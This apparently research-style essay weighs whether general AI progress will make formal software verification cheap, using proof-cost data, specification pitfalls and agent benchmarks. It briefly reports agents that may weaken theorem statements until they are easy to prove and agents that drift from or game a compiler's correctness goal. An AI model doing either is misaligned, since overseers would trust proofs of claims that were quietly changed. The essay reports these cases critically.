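The symbol ∃ means "there exists". Lean compiles the file, which confirms that the statement is well formed, and the prover can then start on the proof. Translating a long proof means repeating this for each step. In the pipeline of *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026), the model receives one step in ordinary language and the Lean code for the earlier steps, and must return exactly one lemma with one placeholder.

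Now suppose the model writes an arrow where the "and" should be:

```
theorem primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p → n < p := by
  sorry
```

This means that there is some number p that is larger than n if it is prime. The number 4 satisfies this for every n because it is not prime, so it doesn't have to be larger than n. Lean compiles the statement and accepts a very short proof, but the theorem no longer shows that there are infinitely many primes.

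There are several ways to catch such errors. Arnal and colleagues had mathematicians write each formal statement and a second expert review it, which is reliable but expensive. A cheaper method is to try to disprove the statement. When Moalla and colleagues ran their prover on 236 conjectures that a public collection listed as open, it found short disproofs of several formal statements. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved by 2003, but the formal translation had left out a hypothesis. Ganguly and colleagues also attempt both a proof and a disproof, after first testing some statements for counterexamples on sample inputs.

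None of this would catch the mistake about primes, because the mistranslated statement is true. Ganguly and colleagues filter out trivial statements, which might catch it. *AIProver* requires the formal proof to prove exactly the stated theorem and to follow the original proof. Euclid's proof multiplies primes together and adds one, so a proof that begins by choosing 4 should look suspicious. But this check needs an original proof to compare with, and people who write requirements for programs seldom have one.

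Liu and colleagues found that their agent sometimes noticed that a statement it was trying to prove was false, and corrected it. This saves time, but the agent could also weaken a statement until it is easy to prove, so a person would need to read the revised version.

Mistranslations do much less harm in training. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to turn about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, far more than people had formalized by hand. Many of the statements differed from the original problems, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them.

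### What Lean and Mathlib contribute

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the current version dates from 2021, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Lean suits language models partly because other programs can read its open goals and error messages. People can also write both a program and its proof in Lean. Its checker is small enough that programmers have written independent versions in different languages, and a disagreement between versions would expose a bug.

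Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, has over 270,000 theorems from more than 750 contributors, according to Lean's developers. A prover can use any of these theorems without proving it again, and a translator can use the library's definitions. Mathlib also supplies training data. AlphaProof learned to write Lean from about 300,000 proof steps in the library before it began to learn from its own attempts.

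Provers have more trouble where Mathlib, Lean's library, covers less of the mathematics they need. Google DeepMind used a separate system for the geometry problem at the 2024 Olympiad because Mathlib lacked much of the necessary geometry. Arnal and colleagues chose theorems that the library doesn't directly cover. In the solutions that Lean accepted from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 94% of the proof code was in supporting definitions and lemmas, not in the proofs of the target theorems. Agents can therefore extend the library, but doing so is most of the work.

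Mathematicians built most of Mathlib for their own purposes, but it can also help verify software. Amazon, for example, protects privacy in data analysis with SampCert, a library of random-number samplers whose correctness proof uses Fourier analysis and the Poisson summation formula from Mathlib.

Proofs about software also require tools that mathematicians don't need. Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean, and other tools turn a program and its specification into proof goals. Lean's developers report that generating these goals inside proof assistants had scaled poorly, and that they built a new framework to make it faster. They conclude that generative AI "is not enough" and that conventional automation matters as much. Finding proofs faster would not remove the bottleneck in generating goals, although a better language model might help engineers write the tools.

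### The argument and the people who make it

The argument for general AI progress has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies will keep improving general models whether or not anybody buys verified software.
2. Skill at mathematics and ordinary programming carries over to proofs about programs.
3. The price of a given level of skill falls over time.
4. Finding proofs will therefore become cheap without early orders from safety-critical customers.

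The first premise seems safe to assume regardless of who funds the models, because people have many other uses for AI that can reason and write code.

The second claim has good support, with some important exceptions. Kan and colleagues' agent, which used a general model, proved every lemma they gave it from a library for verifying concurrent programs. But Ganguly and colleagues' prover, which solved nearly all of the standard benchmark problems, failed to prove almost half of a harder set of statements about Rust programs in 30 minutes each. Those proofs had to deal with loops, changes to memory and numbers that overflow, which competition mathematics seldom involves. It is also unclear how much of the skill carries over from other tasks. The Galois engineer suspected that Anthropic already trained its models on mathematics in Lean, so some of the skill may come from direct practice.

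Moalla and colleagues support the third premise with a direct comparison. On solved research problems, GPT-5.6 Sol running in their loop with a spending limit of $9 a problem matched the score of an older model with a limit of $25. Verification bills may still not shrink, because customers may ask for proofs of more ambitious specifications as the price falls.

Kleppmann comes closest to making the whole argument. In December 2025 he predicted that proofs would become "vastly cheaper" and that formal verification would enter mainstream software engineering. Language models were already good at writing proof scripts, and he expected proof writing to become fully automatic within a few years. He also expected demand to grow, because developers would rather have a proof of AI-written code than review it themselves. In his view, then, demand matters, but it will come from software development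 in general rather than from a few niches.

He acknowledged that specialists still had to guide the models when he wrote, so his prediction of full automation was an extrapolation. He expected the difficulty to move to specifications, though he thought AI could help with those too and regarded mistranslation as a manageable risk. He suspected that the limit would soon be cultural, because developers would take time to realise that these methods had become practical. He was writing about software and did not claim that anyone could cheaply prove how an AI system affects the physical world.

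The Galois engineer expected theorem proving to become "cheap, abundant, and automatic" as general models learned to carry out longer tasks. This would make much careful work in formal methods obsolete. The engineer still expected ideas from the field to be essential, because AI systems would need many of the tools people use to break down and debug proofs.

Kan and colleagues go further and conclude that Claude Opus 4.7 can already write the proofs for advanced verified software without human help. However, people had already designed the logic and stated the lemmas to be proved. Moalla and colleagues are more cautious about software, since they experimented only on mathematics and expect, but have not shown, that their lessons apply to program verification.

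### Whether specialists must still guide the models

One objection is that a tool that needs constant expert supervision will not make proofs cheap. The Galois experiment supported this objection at the time. The engineer asked Claude Code to formalize a 2009 paper about concurrent programs and acted as its "project manager". Halfway through the plan, the agent had written about 2,500 lines of Lean. It occasionally completed a large task in one go, but it usually needed further guidance. Fairly often, it kept trying variations of a fix that did not work.

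The errors that took longest to fix were rare. Sometimes the agent got a concept wrong without producing an error message, repeated the mistake in its comments, and later relied on those comments. Finding and undoing these mistakes took so long that the engineer thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

Later agents have needed much less help. Kan and colleagues allowed theirs up to 30 attempts at each lemma, with no human involved. Arnal and colleagues set tasks closer to the Galois project, because their agents had to invent missing definitions and intermediate lemmas as well as write proofs. GPT-6 Astra still completed 281 of the 341 tasks unaided.

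People are still involved in many larger projects, but they do less of the work. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify part of the Move programming language. According to Lean's developers, the project took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months, though he still had to supply the new proof strategies. In *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician outlined a proof in a few messages and an agent wrote the complete Lean version, which needed substantive correction at only one point.

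These successes do not entirely answer the objection, because the Galois engineer faced a different problem from Kan's and Arnal's agents. In both later experiments, people had fixed the statements in advance. If an agent invented a bad definition, it could waste time or fail, but it could not change the meaning of the final theorem. In the Galois project, the definitions were a large part of the result. Lean could check theorems about them, but not whether they matched the concepts in the paper. The engineer thought that only a careful and arduous audit of the whole formalization could settle this.

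Specialists are therefore becoming less necessary for finding proofs than for deciding what to prove. How much this matters depends on how hard the statement being proved is to read. Lean's developers describe a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved it correct without human help. The main theorem, which takes only a few lines, is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. Anyone who can read Lean can check that this is a sensible requirement. But a compressor and decompressor that just copied their input would meet it too, so the theorem alone does not show that the library compresses anything.

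## The case that proof is no longer the main cost

A machine proved the zlib theorem without human help, but people still had to judge the theorem. Some researchers and companies expect this to become typical. They argue that once machines write the proofs, most of the expense lies in deciding what to prove, formally describing real languages and processors, keeping proofs up to date, and connecting parts that different teams have verified.

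This seems to contradict Kan and colleagues, who blame the scarcity of verified software on the need to write proofs by hand. But both claims could be true if proof was the largest cost until machines took it over, and something else became the largest cost afterwards.

### How much cheap proofs can save

Suppose finding proofs makes up a share s of the total cost of a verified system and becomes k times cheaper, while everything else costs the same as before. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

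(1 − s) + s/k.

If s = 0.7 and k = 100, this comes to 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307, so the total cost falls about 3.3-fold. Even free proofs would leave 0.3 of the original cost, so further improvements in proof search could save almost nothing more. The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, which comes from the computer architect Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about the limits of parallel computing.

The 70% figure is only illustrative. Cheaper proofs alone could cut the total cost tenfold only if finding proofs made up at least 90% of it. Measured shares vary widely, partly because people measured different things.

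In the seL4 project, finding proofs took 11 of the 20 person-years of proof work, or 55%. The share would be higher for a second kernel, which could reuse the tools built in the other 9 person-years. *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (2020) implies a much lower share for Tokeneer, a secure-entry system commissioned by the US National Security Agency. The original team spent 233.5 hours writing the specification and checking it with informal proofs. Encoding that specification for an automatic prover and proving all 523 goals would take an engineer an estimated 40 to 120 hours, or 15% to 34% of the total time for both efforts.

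*What's in a Proof?* (2025) recorded how experts spend their time when they write verified programs. Those using the language F* spent 55–65% of their time on specification and proof together, and most of the rest on the program. Time spent on specification is hard to separate from time spent on proof, because participants who got stuck on a proof went back and changed the specification.

*Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on machine time. It describes Accord, a system that uses language models to write both specifications and proofs for C libraries. Proving took over 82% of the machine time in every library measured.

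| What the researchers measured | Share spent on proof | Fall in that total if proofs were free |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, labour on proof and tools | 55% | 2.2-fold |
| Tokeneer, labour on specification and proof | 15–34% | 1.2- to 1.5-fold |
| F* experts' time | Less than 55–65%, which includes specification | Less than 2.2- to 2.9-fold |
| Accord, machine time | Over 82% | At least 5.6-fold |

The Accord result counts against the view that proof is no longer the main cost. It leaves out human review, but that took only an estimated 25.65 hours for 259 functions, or about six minutes each. Review may have been this quick partly because the team proved only memory safety for most of the libraries, meaning that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Nearly every program needs this property, so reviewers had less to decide than they would for a specification of everything a program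 should do. Li and colleagues also warn that the reviewers may have missed omissions.

The formula assumes that cheaper proofs leave the other costs unchanged, but those costs may rise or fall. An attempted proof can expose a mistake in the specification, as happened in the seL4 project. Accord's example is a function that counts the items in a list. The proof fails until somebody adds the condition that the list is short enough for its length to fit in a C integer. Cheaper proof attempts would therefore make some specification errors cheaper to find.

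But the other costs may rise if customers respond with more ambitious specifications. *SWE-Proof* (2026) compares several specifications of the same one-line software fix. Verification took 3.5 seconds when the specification described a single object, and 19.9 seconds when it also described the caller's permissions and both ways the code could finish. The richer specification was also harder to audit. Auditors looking for loopholes tried twenty candidate implementations for it and nine for the simpler one.

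### Deciding what to prove

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another might want to remove every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both requirements are easy to state formally, and a program for either is easy to prove correct, but no proof can show which one the user wanted.

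Experts can also approve a specification that is wrong. Lahiri describes one for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because it didn't require the result to include all the common elements.

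An automated method exposed this mistake. It starts from an input with a known answer, in this case the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, whose common elements are 2 and 3. A good specification accepts that answer. The method then makes wrong answers by altering the right one and counts how many the specification rejects. In all, it found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed. But someone still has to supply the right answers, and Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

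Such mistakes turn up in working software. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon. Chip designers have a similar problem, which *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* calls vacuous properties. For example, "every request gets a reply" is true of any chip, even a faulty one, if the assumptions accidentally rule out requests.

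### The software beneath a proof

The verified version of zlib shows what can go wrong outside a proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, a programmer describes removing the library's theorems and documentation and telling a Claude agent to attack the rest. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code in nearly 106 million runs over about 19 hours.

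They did find an error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, using the extra 24 for its own records. It holds this sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them, overwriting the memory beyond. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered the error.

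The zlib theorem was still true, because it is about a mathematical function. The compiled program behaves like that function only if the runtime works, so the runtime is part of the trusted base.

The agent also crashed the program with a small file whose stated data size was several exabytes. No theorems covered the code that reads the stated size. The proofs about the Rust code in SymCrypt, a widely used cryptographic library, also leave out the code that connects it to C, as *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) explains.

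An intensive attack found nothing wrong with the code the proofs covered, so these bugs do not show that the proofs were worthless. An AI agent found the bugs in only a weekend. All Lean users share one runtime, so a single repair helps all of them.

### Describing real languages

A proof about a program also needs a formal semantics, a mathematical account of what every expression in the language means. Many languages have none. Banks and governments still depend on COBOL, for instance, but each vendor sells its own version. According to A Strange Attractor, researchers attempted a semantics for COBOL in the 1990s and admitted that it applied to only 40% of the language.

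Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes the same obstacle in a project that used AI heavily. Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, is building Solidus, a verified compiler for Solidity, the most popular language for programs that run on a blockchain. No human read or wrote any of the compiler's code. AI agents, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6, built and verified its back half, which translates an intermediate language into blockchain instructions. They worked for over 1,700 hours, at a cost of about $150,000.

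The front half, which would translate Solidity into the intermediate language, doesn't exist yet, partly because Solidity had no formal semantics. Its only complete definition was the behaviour of its compiler, solc. Until somebody defines mathematically what a Solidity program means, nobody can state the theorem that a compiler preserves that meaning.

Paradigm therefore built a semantics and expects it to contain many undetected errors. To find them, Paradigm runs a public challenge, Spec Hunt, in which people score points for finding cases where the semantics differs from solc. Automated tests confirm each discrepancy, and an AI agent then corrects the semantics or refers the problem to a person. This should make many errors easy to find, but testing can't show that none remain.

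People also had to decide what the compiler's theorem should be, because it kept changing as the agents worked on the proof. Paradigm found that agents left to judge such changes tended to drift from the goal or game it. The final theorem leaves out gas, the fee for running a program on the blockchain, so a compiler could satisfy it while producing programs that are expensive to run. On Paradigm's tests, Solidus produced almost three times as much code as solc.

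One way to avoid the problem is to do without a high-level language. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes AI agents that write processor instructions directly, together with Lean proofs about them. Adding two 256-bit numbers takes 30 instructions. The specification states that the sum replaces one of the numbers in memory, and the proof takes 20 lines. Writing instructions directly removes the compiler and the language from the trusted base, and processor instructions are simpler to describe than C or Rust. But owners of existing software would need to have it rewritten, and they would still need a specification.

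### Connecting verified parts

A programming language can have too many formal semantics. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* counts dozens of incompatible formalizations of C and related models. Suppose one team proves a component correct using a definition in which adding 1 to the largest representable integer gives a negative number, and another team verifies a second component using a definition in which this is an error. Nobody can combine their theorems until someone proves how the two definitions relate.

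Relating 24 definitions to each other directly means covering 276 pairs, whereas translating them all into one common definition takes only 24 translations. Galois wants every major language to have a single foundation like this, and thinks AI now makes the work much faster. Galois is a formal methods company and would benefit from such a programme, but railways, the seL4 team and Leroy did all build on different tools.

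Sharing a definition of C isn't enough either. Li and colleagues consider a small library in which one function adds an item to a list and another returns the list's length. The first draft of the specification for adding an item guaranteed only that memory would afterwards hold some valid list. But the length function requires a list short enough to count, which this didn't guarantee. Each function had a valid proof, yet nobody could have proved that a program using both was safe. The corrected specification guarantees that memory will hold the old list with the new item at its front.

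To find such gaps, Accord also writes a formal description of the order in which a program may call a library's functions, and proves that each call leaves in place the conditions the next one needs. It did this for five of the seven cases studied. People then had to judge whether the permitted orders covered everything users would reasonably want to do.

### Keeping proofs current

The software engineers and academics interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) considered code that changes often harder to verify because changes can invalidate existing proofs. A proof can also stop working when the code stays the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Ochem, an executive at the verification company AdaCore, writes that the latest version of the company's prover could no longer verify code he had proved correct seven years earlier. He knew how to repair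 the proof but put off the several days of work until he could give it to an AI agent.

Repairing broken proofs is a good task for AI because the specification stays the same, so the prover can confirm that the repair worked. Many repairs are small. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested what happens to proofs when programmers reorganise code without changing what it does. In one class of broken proofs, changing a single name fixed 109 of the 139 eligible for that repair. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, the machine-written ones survived 43% of the changes, compared with 11% for the benchmark's reference proofs.

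AI can handle some larger repairs too. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that fixes bugs in a verified compiler and then updates the correctness proof to match. Better proof search should also help. *ProofCoder* (2026) raised the share of software proofs that an agent could complete from 47% to 60% and roughly halved the cost of running the model, although it was tested on writing proofs rather than repairing them.

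Much of the maintenance cost will therefore probably fall along with the cost of finding proofs. The exception is the cost of changing what the system should do. When the seL4 developers added a new kind of permission, someone had to decide what the kernel should now guarantee, and a prover can't check that decision.

### How well AI writes specifications

AI can also draft specifications, which involves more than autoformalizing mathematical statements because the requirements are often incomplete. Lahiri reports that specifications written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. More recent tests show that such drafts are hard to rely on.

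Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models problems from programming contests, each with a C program that might solve it, and asked them to write a specification without knowing whether the program was correct. For 903 faulty programs, a faithful specification should have made verification fail. The researchers could classify each model's specification as faithful for only about a quarter of these programs.

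When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the specifications, 33 of the 903 programs, or 4%, were faulty but passed, which was the most dangerous outcome. In 27 of those cases the model had apparently followed the program's mistake, and in the other 6 its specification was too weak to expose the mistake.

These results probably understate what AI can do. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, and more capable models have since appeared. They also couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been right. But GPT-5.5 wrote many more syntactically valid specifications than the other two models, and barely more that were faithful. Feedback from the verifier didn't reliably help either. Across the three models, a procedure with several rounds of feedback raised the faithful share from 25% to 29%, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better when the same procedure stopped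 before the feedback.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) also reports only modest success on 303 C functions, though it tested older models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. *LiveFMBench* (2026) reports that agents still failed to produce correct specifications, and that a plausible specification may contain a subtle error, such as an incomplete condition on the inputs.

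AI does better when the checker can catch its mistakes. A large program needs specifications for its internal functions as well as for the functions that users call. If an internal specification is false, its own proof fails, and if it is too weak, the proofs that depend on it fail. A model can therefore revise internal specifications as it would proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents a system that wrote all the internal specifications and proofs needed for a full verification in 11.4 hours, for $467 in model fees. But the system started from a trusted library and contracts stating what the code should require and guarantee.

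AI can also make it easier to find out what people want. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that writes several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. The study used small benchmark problems, and users can only answer if they can recognize the right output by looking at it.

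### What a checker can and cannot settle

A recent mathematical result shows how little people may need to read when they already agree on the statement. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Lean's developers announced "full confidence" in it the next day.

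The Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities divided the work of checking the proof. Software compiled all 175,187 modules, and several independent checkers accepted the proof, although some further checks were still running on 22 November. The communities separately confirmed that the formal statement matched the accepted mathematical definition of the Riemann hypothesis. This was manageable because the statement is short and mathematicians had agreed on it long ago. Software owners seldom have a short, agreed statement of what their program should do. Metz observes in the New York Times article *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use a program.

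The questions about a verified system therefore differ in what can settle them:

| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the program meet the specification, under the stated assumptions? | A proof checker |
| Do two formal definitions of a language agree? | A proof checker, once somebody has stated how they should correspond |
| Does a formal definition match the real compiler or processor? | Tests can reveal differences, but cannot rule them out |
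| Does the specification reject a particular wrong output? | Software, once a person has said that the output is wrong |
| Does the specification express what the owner wants? | Only the owner |

A bug that Accord helped find in openHiTLS, an industrial cryptographic library, shows why a person has to answer the last question. The specification Accord wrote for a function that stores random data required the program to have chosen an algorithm first. The function's own proof didn't need this condition. The reviewer looked at what the condition excluded and found that storing the data before choosing an algorithm could make the library read past the end of a buffer. The checker didn't flag this because the specification didn't cover that order. The developers have since fixed the bug.

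### Who would lower the other costs

If proofs make up 70% of the cost, making them free would cut the total by a factor of 3.3. Halving the other costs too would cut it by a factor of 6.7. For general AI progress to make verification cheap, it therefore has to help with more than proofs. Kleppmann expects AI to help write specifications, and the results so far support him more on maintenance and internal specifications than on deciding what a whole system should do. More work may remain for guaranteed-safe AI, which also needs a model of the physical world and acceptance by regulators.

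None of this shows that safety-critical customers would lower the remaining costs. These customers know what they want from a system, and a language model has to learn it from them. But one customer's specification makes the next customer's cheaper only to the extent that their requirements overlap.

Work on semantics, runtimes and connections between tools is easier to reuse, but most of the benefit goes to others, so each customer may spend too little on it. This work can also start without a railway or grid operator. For example, a cryptocurrency investor used general-purpose models to produce the semantics for Solidus.

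## What machine-written proofs cost today

A coding agent can now re-prove a research library for roughly a dollar a lemma if people have already divided the work into lemmas. Agents that must find the intermediate lemmas themselves often fail, even on small programs. Published prices for one machine-written proof range from about 25 cents to nearly $1,000, partly because the proofs range from three-line steps to research results, and partly because some prices leave out failed attempts.

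### Re-proving the Iris library

Researchers use Iris, a library for the proof assistant Rocq, to verify programs in which several threads run at once and share memory. A proof has to cover every order in which the threads might act, and a hard lemma can take an expert days. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues used Iris to test Aria, their system for running a general coding agent against a proof checker.

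They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and kept the statements. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, had no access to the internet or version history, so it could not look up the old proofs. Aria passed Rocq's error messages and open goals back to the agent, and stopped any step that ran for more than five minutes, because some proof commands never finish.

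Aria proved every lemma, and then did the same for three other collections:

| Collection | Lemmas | Proved at first attempt | Most retries on one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Rust library proofs | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Part of Iris not yet ported to Lean | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The Rust lemmas concern the safety of standard components such as locks and shared pointers. Earlier language-model provers had proved only about one in eight of the theorems in Reglang, a library about regular languages. The Iris core took 380 hours of model time, an average of 321 seconds per lemma, though the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours.

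Kan and colleagues ran Aria on a flat-rate subscription and give no cost per lemma, but it can be roughly estimated from another paper. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Leang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the time and the cost, at metered prices, of running a slightly newer Claude model through Claude Code. The successful proofs cost 16 to 20 cents a minute. At that rate, the Iris core would have cost between $3,700 and $4,500, or about a dollar a lemma. This estimate could easily be two or three times too high or too low, because agents differ in how much text they send to the model.

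This is very cheap, but people had already done much of the work by writing every statement and choosing lemmas that broke each large argument into manageable steps. The Lean version divides the mathematics of 49 Rocq lemmas into 72 smaller ones. Aria proved 90.3% of the smaller lemmas at the first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the larger ones. The 72 took just under two hours in total and the 49 just over two, so in this case smaller steps made the proofs more reliable but saved little time.

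The original Iris proofs were also public and may have been in Claude's training data. Kan and colleagues say that, apart from trivial cases, Aria's proofs differ from the originals. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because a model could reuse the idea of a proof from its training data and write it differently. The 72 Lean lemmas are a better test, since nobody had proved them in Lean before, but their Rocq counterparts were public too.

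The result also depends on the model. On 40 lemmas with short proofs, the open model Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.7 but took about seven times as long. On proofs longer than about 50 lines, Kimi often failed even after 30 retries, while Opus 4.7 could write proofs of more than 200 lines.

### Proving a whole repository

Most verification projects start without a complete list of lemmas, a situation that the Vero benchmark approximates. Each Vero task is an existing software repository, translated into Lean and supplied with specifications. In the proof-only version, the agent receives the programs and the theorems to prove about them, but must find any intermediate lemmas itself. A task counts as solved only when Lean accepts the complete result.

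*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer et al., 2026) tested ordinary coding agents on 43 of these tasks, with a limit of $60 and eight hours per task. None solved more than three. The paper's own system, CoCo-Prover, solved 26 (60.5%) with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 23 with GPT-5.6-Terra and 6 with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

An agent can score well on single theorems and still do poorly on whole repositories, because small failure rates compound. If it proves each theorem with probability p, and the theorems are independent, it completes a task of n theorems with probability pⁿ. For 56 theorems, a success rate of 95% on each gives a 6% chance of proving them all, and a rate of 99% gives 57%. This is a simplification, since real theorems aren't independent and one missing lemma can block many of them.

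One Vero task has 56 theorems about a small library that stores ranges of whole numbers, merges overlapping ranges, and cuts pieces out of them. One theorem states that merging never changes which numbers the ranges cover. Another states that the order of the original list doesn't affect the merged result. A coding agent running GPT-5.6-Terra proved 5 of the 56, while CoCo-Prover proved all of them with the same model.

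CoCo-Prover keeps a graph of the open goals and the lemmas they depend on. A language model uses the graph to select the next step and set how much to spend on reasoning. It can run conventional automation (which incurs no model fees), call another model to write a proof, propose a new lemma, or abandon an approach and return to an earlier point.

In this task, the system invented 55 helper lemmas that appear in the final proof. The lemma that the sorting stage puts the ranges in order supports 31 of the 56 theorems. The system also proposed a false lemma, that inserting a range into a list always produces a list without empty ranges. Before trying to prove it, the system found a counterexample, a list that already contained an empty range. It then added the missing condition and proved the corrected lemma. It backtracked 52 times and spent about $19, or 35 cents per theorem.

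Aria failed on nothing, but it had advantages that CoCo-Prover lacked. The Iris lemmas came with a decomposition that experts had refined for years, whereas CoCo-Prover had to invent almost one lemma for every theorem it proved. Aria also ran a stronger model and had no spending limit. Running Aria on Vero would help to separate these advantages from the quality of the system itself.

CoCo-Prover did nearly as well on single functions as Aria had on lemmas. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it solved all 161 problems in one benchmark and all 189 in another, at average prices of $0.62 and $1.30 per problem. It solved 69 of 77 in a third benchmark, which is based on classical algorithms. In each case the researchers supplied the program and the specification, so these prices cover only the proof.

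### Why the same theorem can cost four times as much

Yao and colleagues also gave four agents the same theorem to prove, with the same model and token prices. The theorem is that if a program writes the numbers from 0 to n with spaces between them, splitting its output at the spaces gives the numbers back. A proof needs several fiddly lemmas, including one that a number written in decimal never contains a space.

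CoCo-Prover proved the theorem for $2.36. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, found much the same proof for $8.67. An open-source prover called Humanize needed $10.74, and another, Ax-Prover-Base, failed after spending $5.48.

Codex spent most of its money on rereading. Model providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and an agent typically sends the whole conversation again at every step. If each of n steps adds t tokens, the small pieces into which models divide text, the model reads about

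t · n²/2

tokens in all. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the reading. Codex took about 193 steps and read 27 million tokens. OpenAI charges only a tenth of the normal price for text that its servers have recently processed, but this repeated text still accounted for $6.67 of the bill. CoCo-Prover showed the model only the material relevant to each goal, and so read 2.5 million tokens.

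Humanize wasted money differently, by repeating work it had already done. It ran nine rounds, each with a fresh agent, and the eight unsuccessful rounds cost $9.05. The third agent proved one of the difficult lemmas but did not save it in the proof file, so later agents had to prove it again.

This example somewhat overstates CoCo-Prover's usual savings. Across the three function-level benchmarks, it was only 1% to 31% cheaper than Humanize on problems that both solved with the GPT or Gemini model. The savings were larger with DeepSeek's model, which often used up its time on long reasoning or gave up.

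Xu and colleagues' system, AoA, reduces rereading by having the model edit the proof as a tree. Most agents edit it as a text file. When the checker reports an error on line 40, the agent has to find that line in the file and often query separately for what remained to be proved there. Its edit then shifts the later line numbers, so it has to find its place again. In AoA, each branch of the tree shows what remains to be proved there, and after every edit, the system reports what changed.

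Xu and colleagues compared AoA with an agent from Amazon on problems that both solved. AoA made 3.9 to 8.9 times fewer tool calls and cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less. These cost figures assume both agents benefited equally from the discount on repeated text. Without that adjustment, AoA cost 5.7 to 17.9 times less, but much of that gap came from a setting anyone could change. AoA also uses a new proof language that leaves small logical steps to conventional provers, and they could not separate the language's effect from the tree's.

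Another way to save money is to keep the model from working directly on the formulas that verification tools generate. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel. A loop reads a string two characters at a time, and the goal is to show that the loop's current position never falls before the start of the string. This is obvious from the code, because the position only moves forward. But the verification tool turns the goal into a formula with dozens of variables and conditions about memory addresses and integer sizes.

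Zhao and colleagues' agent, LemmaNet, reads the program and writes a simple version of the goal in the program's terms. It then looks for helper lemmas that connect this version to the tool's formula. In this case it needed two. One was that two positions lie in the same block of memory if one is at or before the other, and the second was that moving the later position forward then preserves their order. The final proof is still of the original formula, so a mistake in the simple version can't make a false result pass. LemmaNet outperformed two earlier agents by 27% to 52% on goals from real programs and a verification competition.

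### What the published prices count

The following prices have different units, and at least half of them count only successes:

| System and task | Price | Unit | Failed attempts included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo-Prover, three function-level benchmarks | $0.25–$2.89 | Solved problem | No |
| CoCo-Prover, one Vero task | $0.35 | Theorem | Yes, but it proved all 56 |
| CoCo-Prover, goals generated from C and Why3 programs | $0.41–$2.18 | Solved goal | No |
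| AoA, goals generated from Why3 programs | $3.90–$10.60 | Solved goal | No |
| Amazon's agent, sample of the same Why3 goals | $12.70–$32.00 | Solved goal | No |
| AxProverBase, several benchmarks | $12.60 | Problem | Not stated |
| Aleph, undergraduate competition mathematics | $68 | Problem | Not stated |
| Archon, research-level mathematics | $975 | Problem | Not stated |

Why3 is a tool that turns a program and its specification into proof goals. The per-problem averages for CoCo-Prover come from Yao and colleagues' total costs for solved problems, and the ranges reflect different models and benchmarks. Xu and colleagues quote the last three prices from other teams and don't say whether those prices cover failures.

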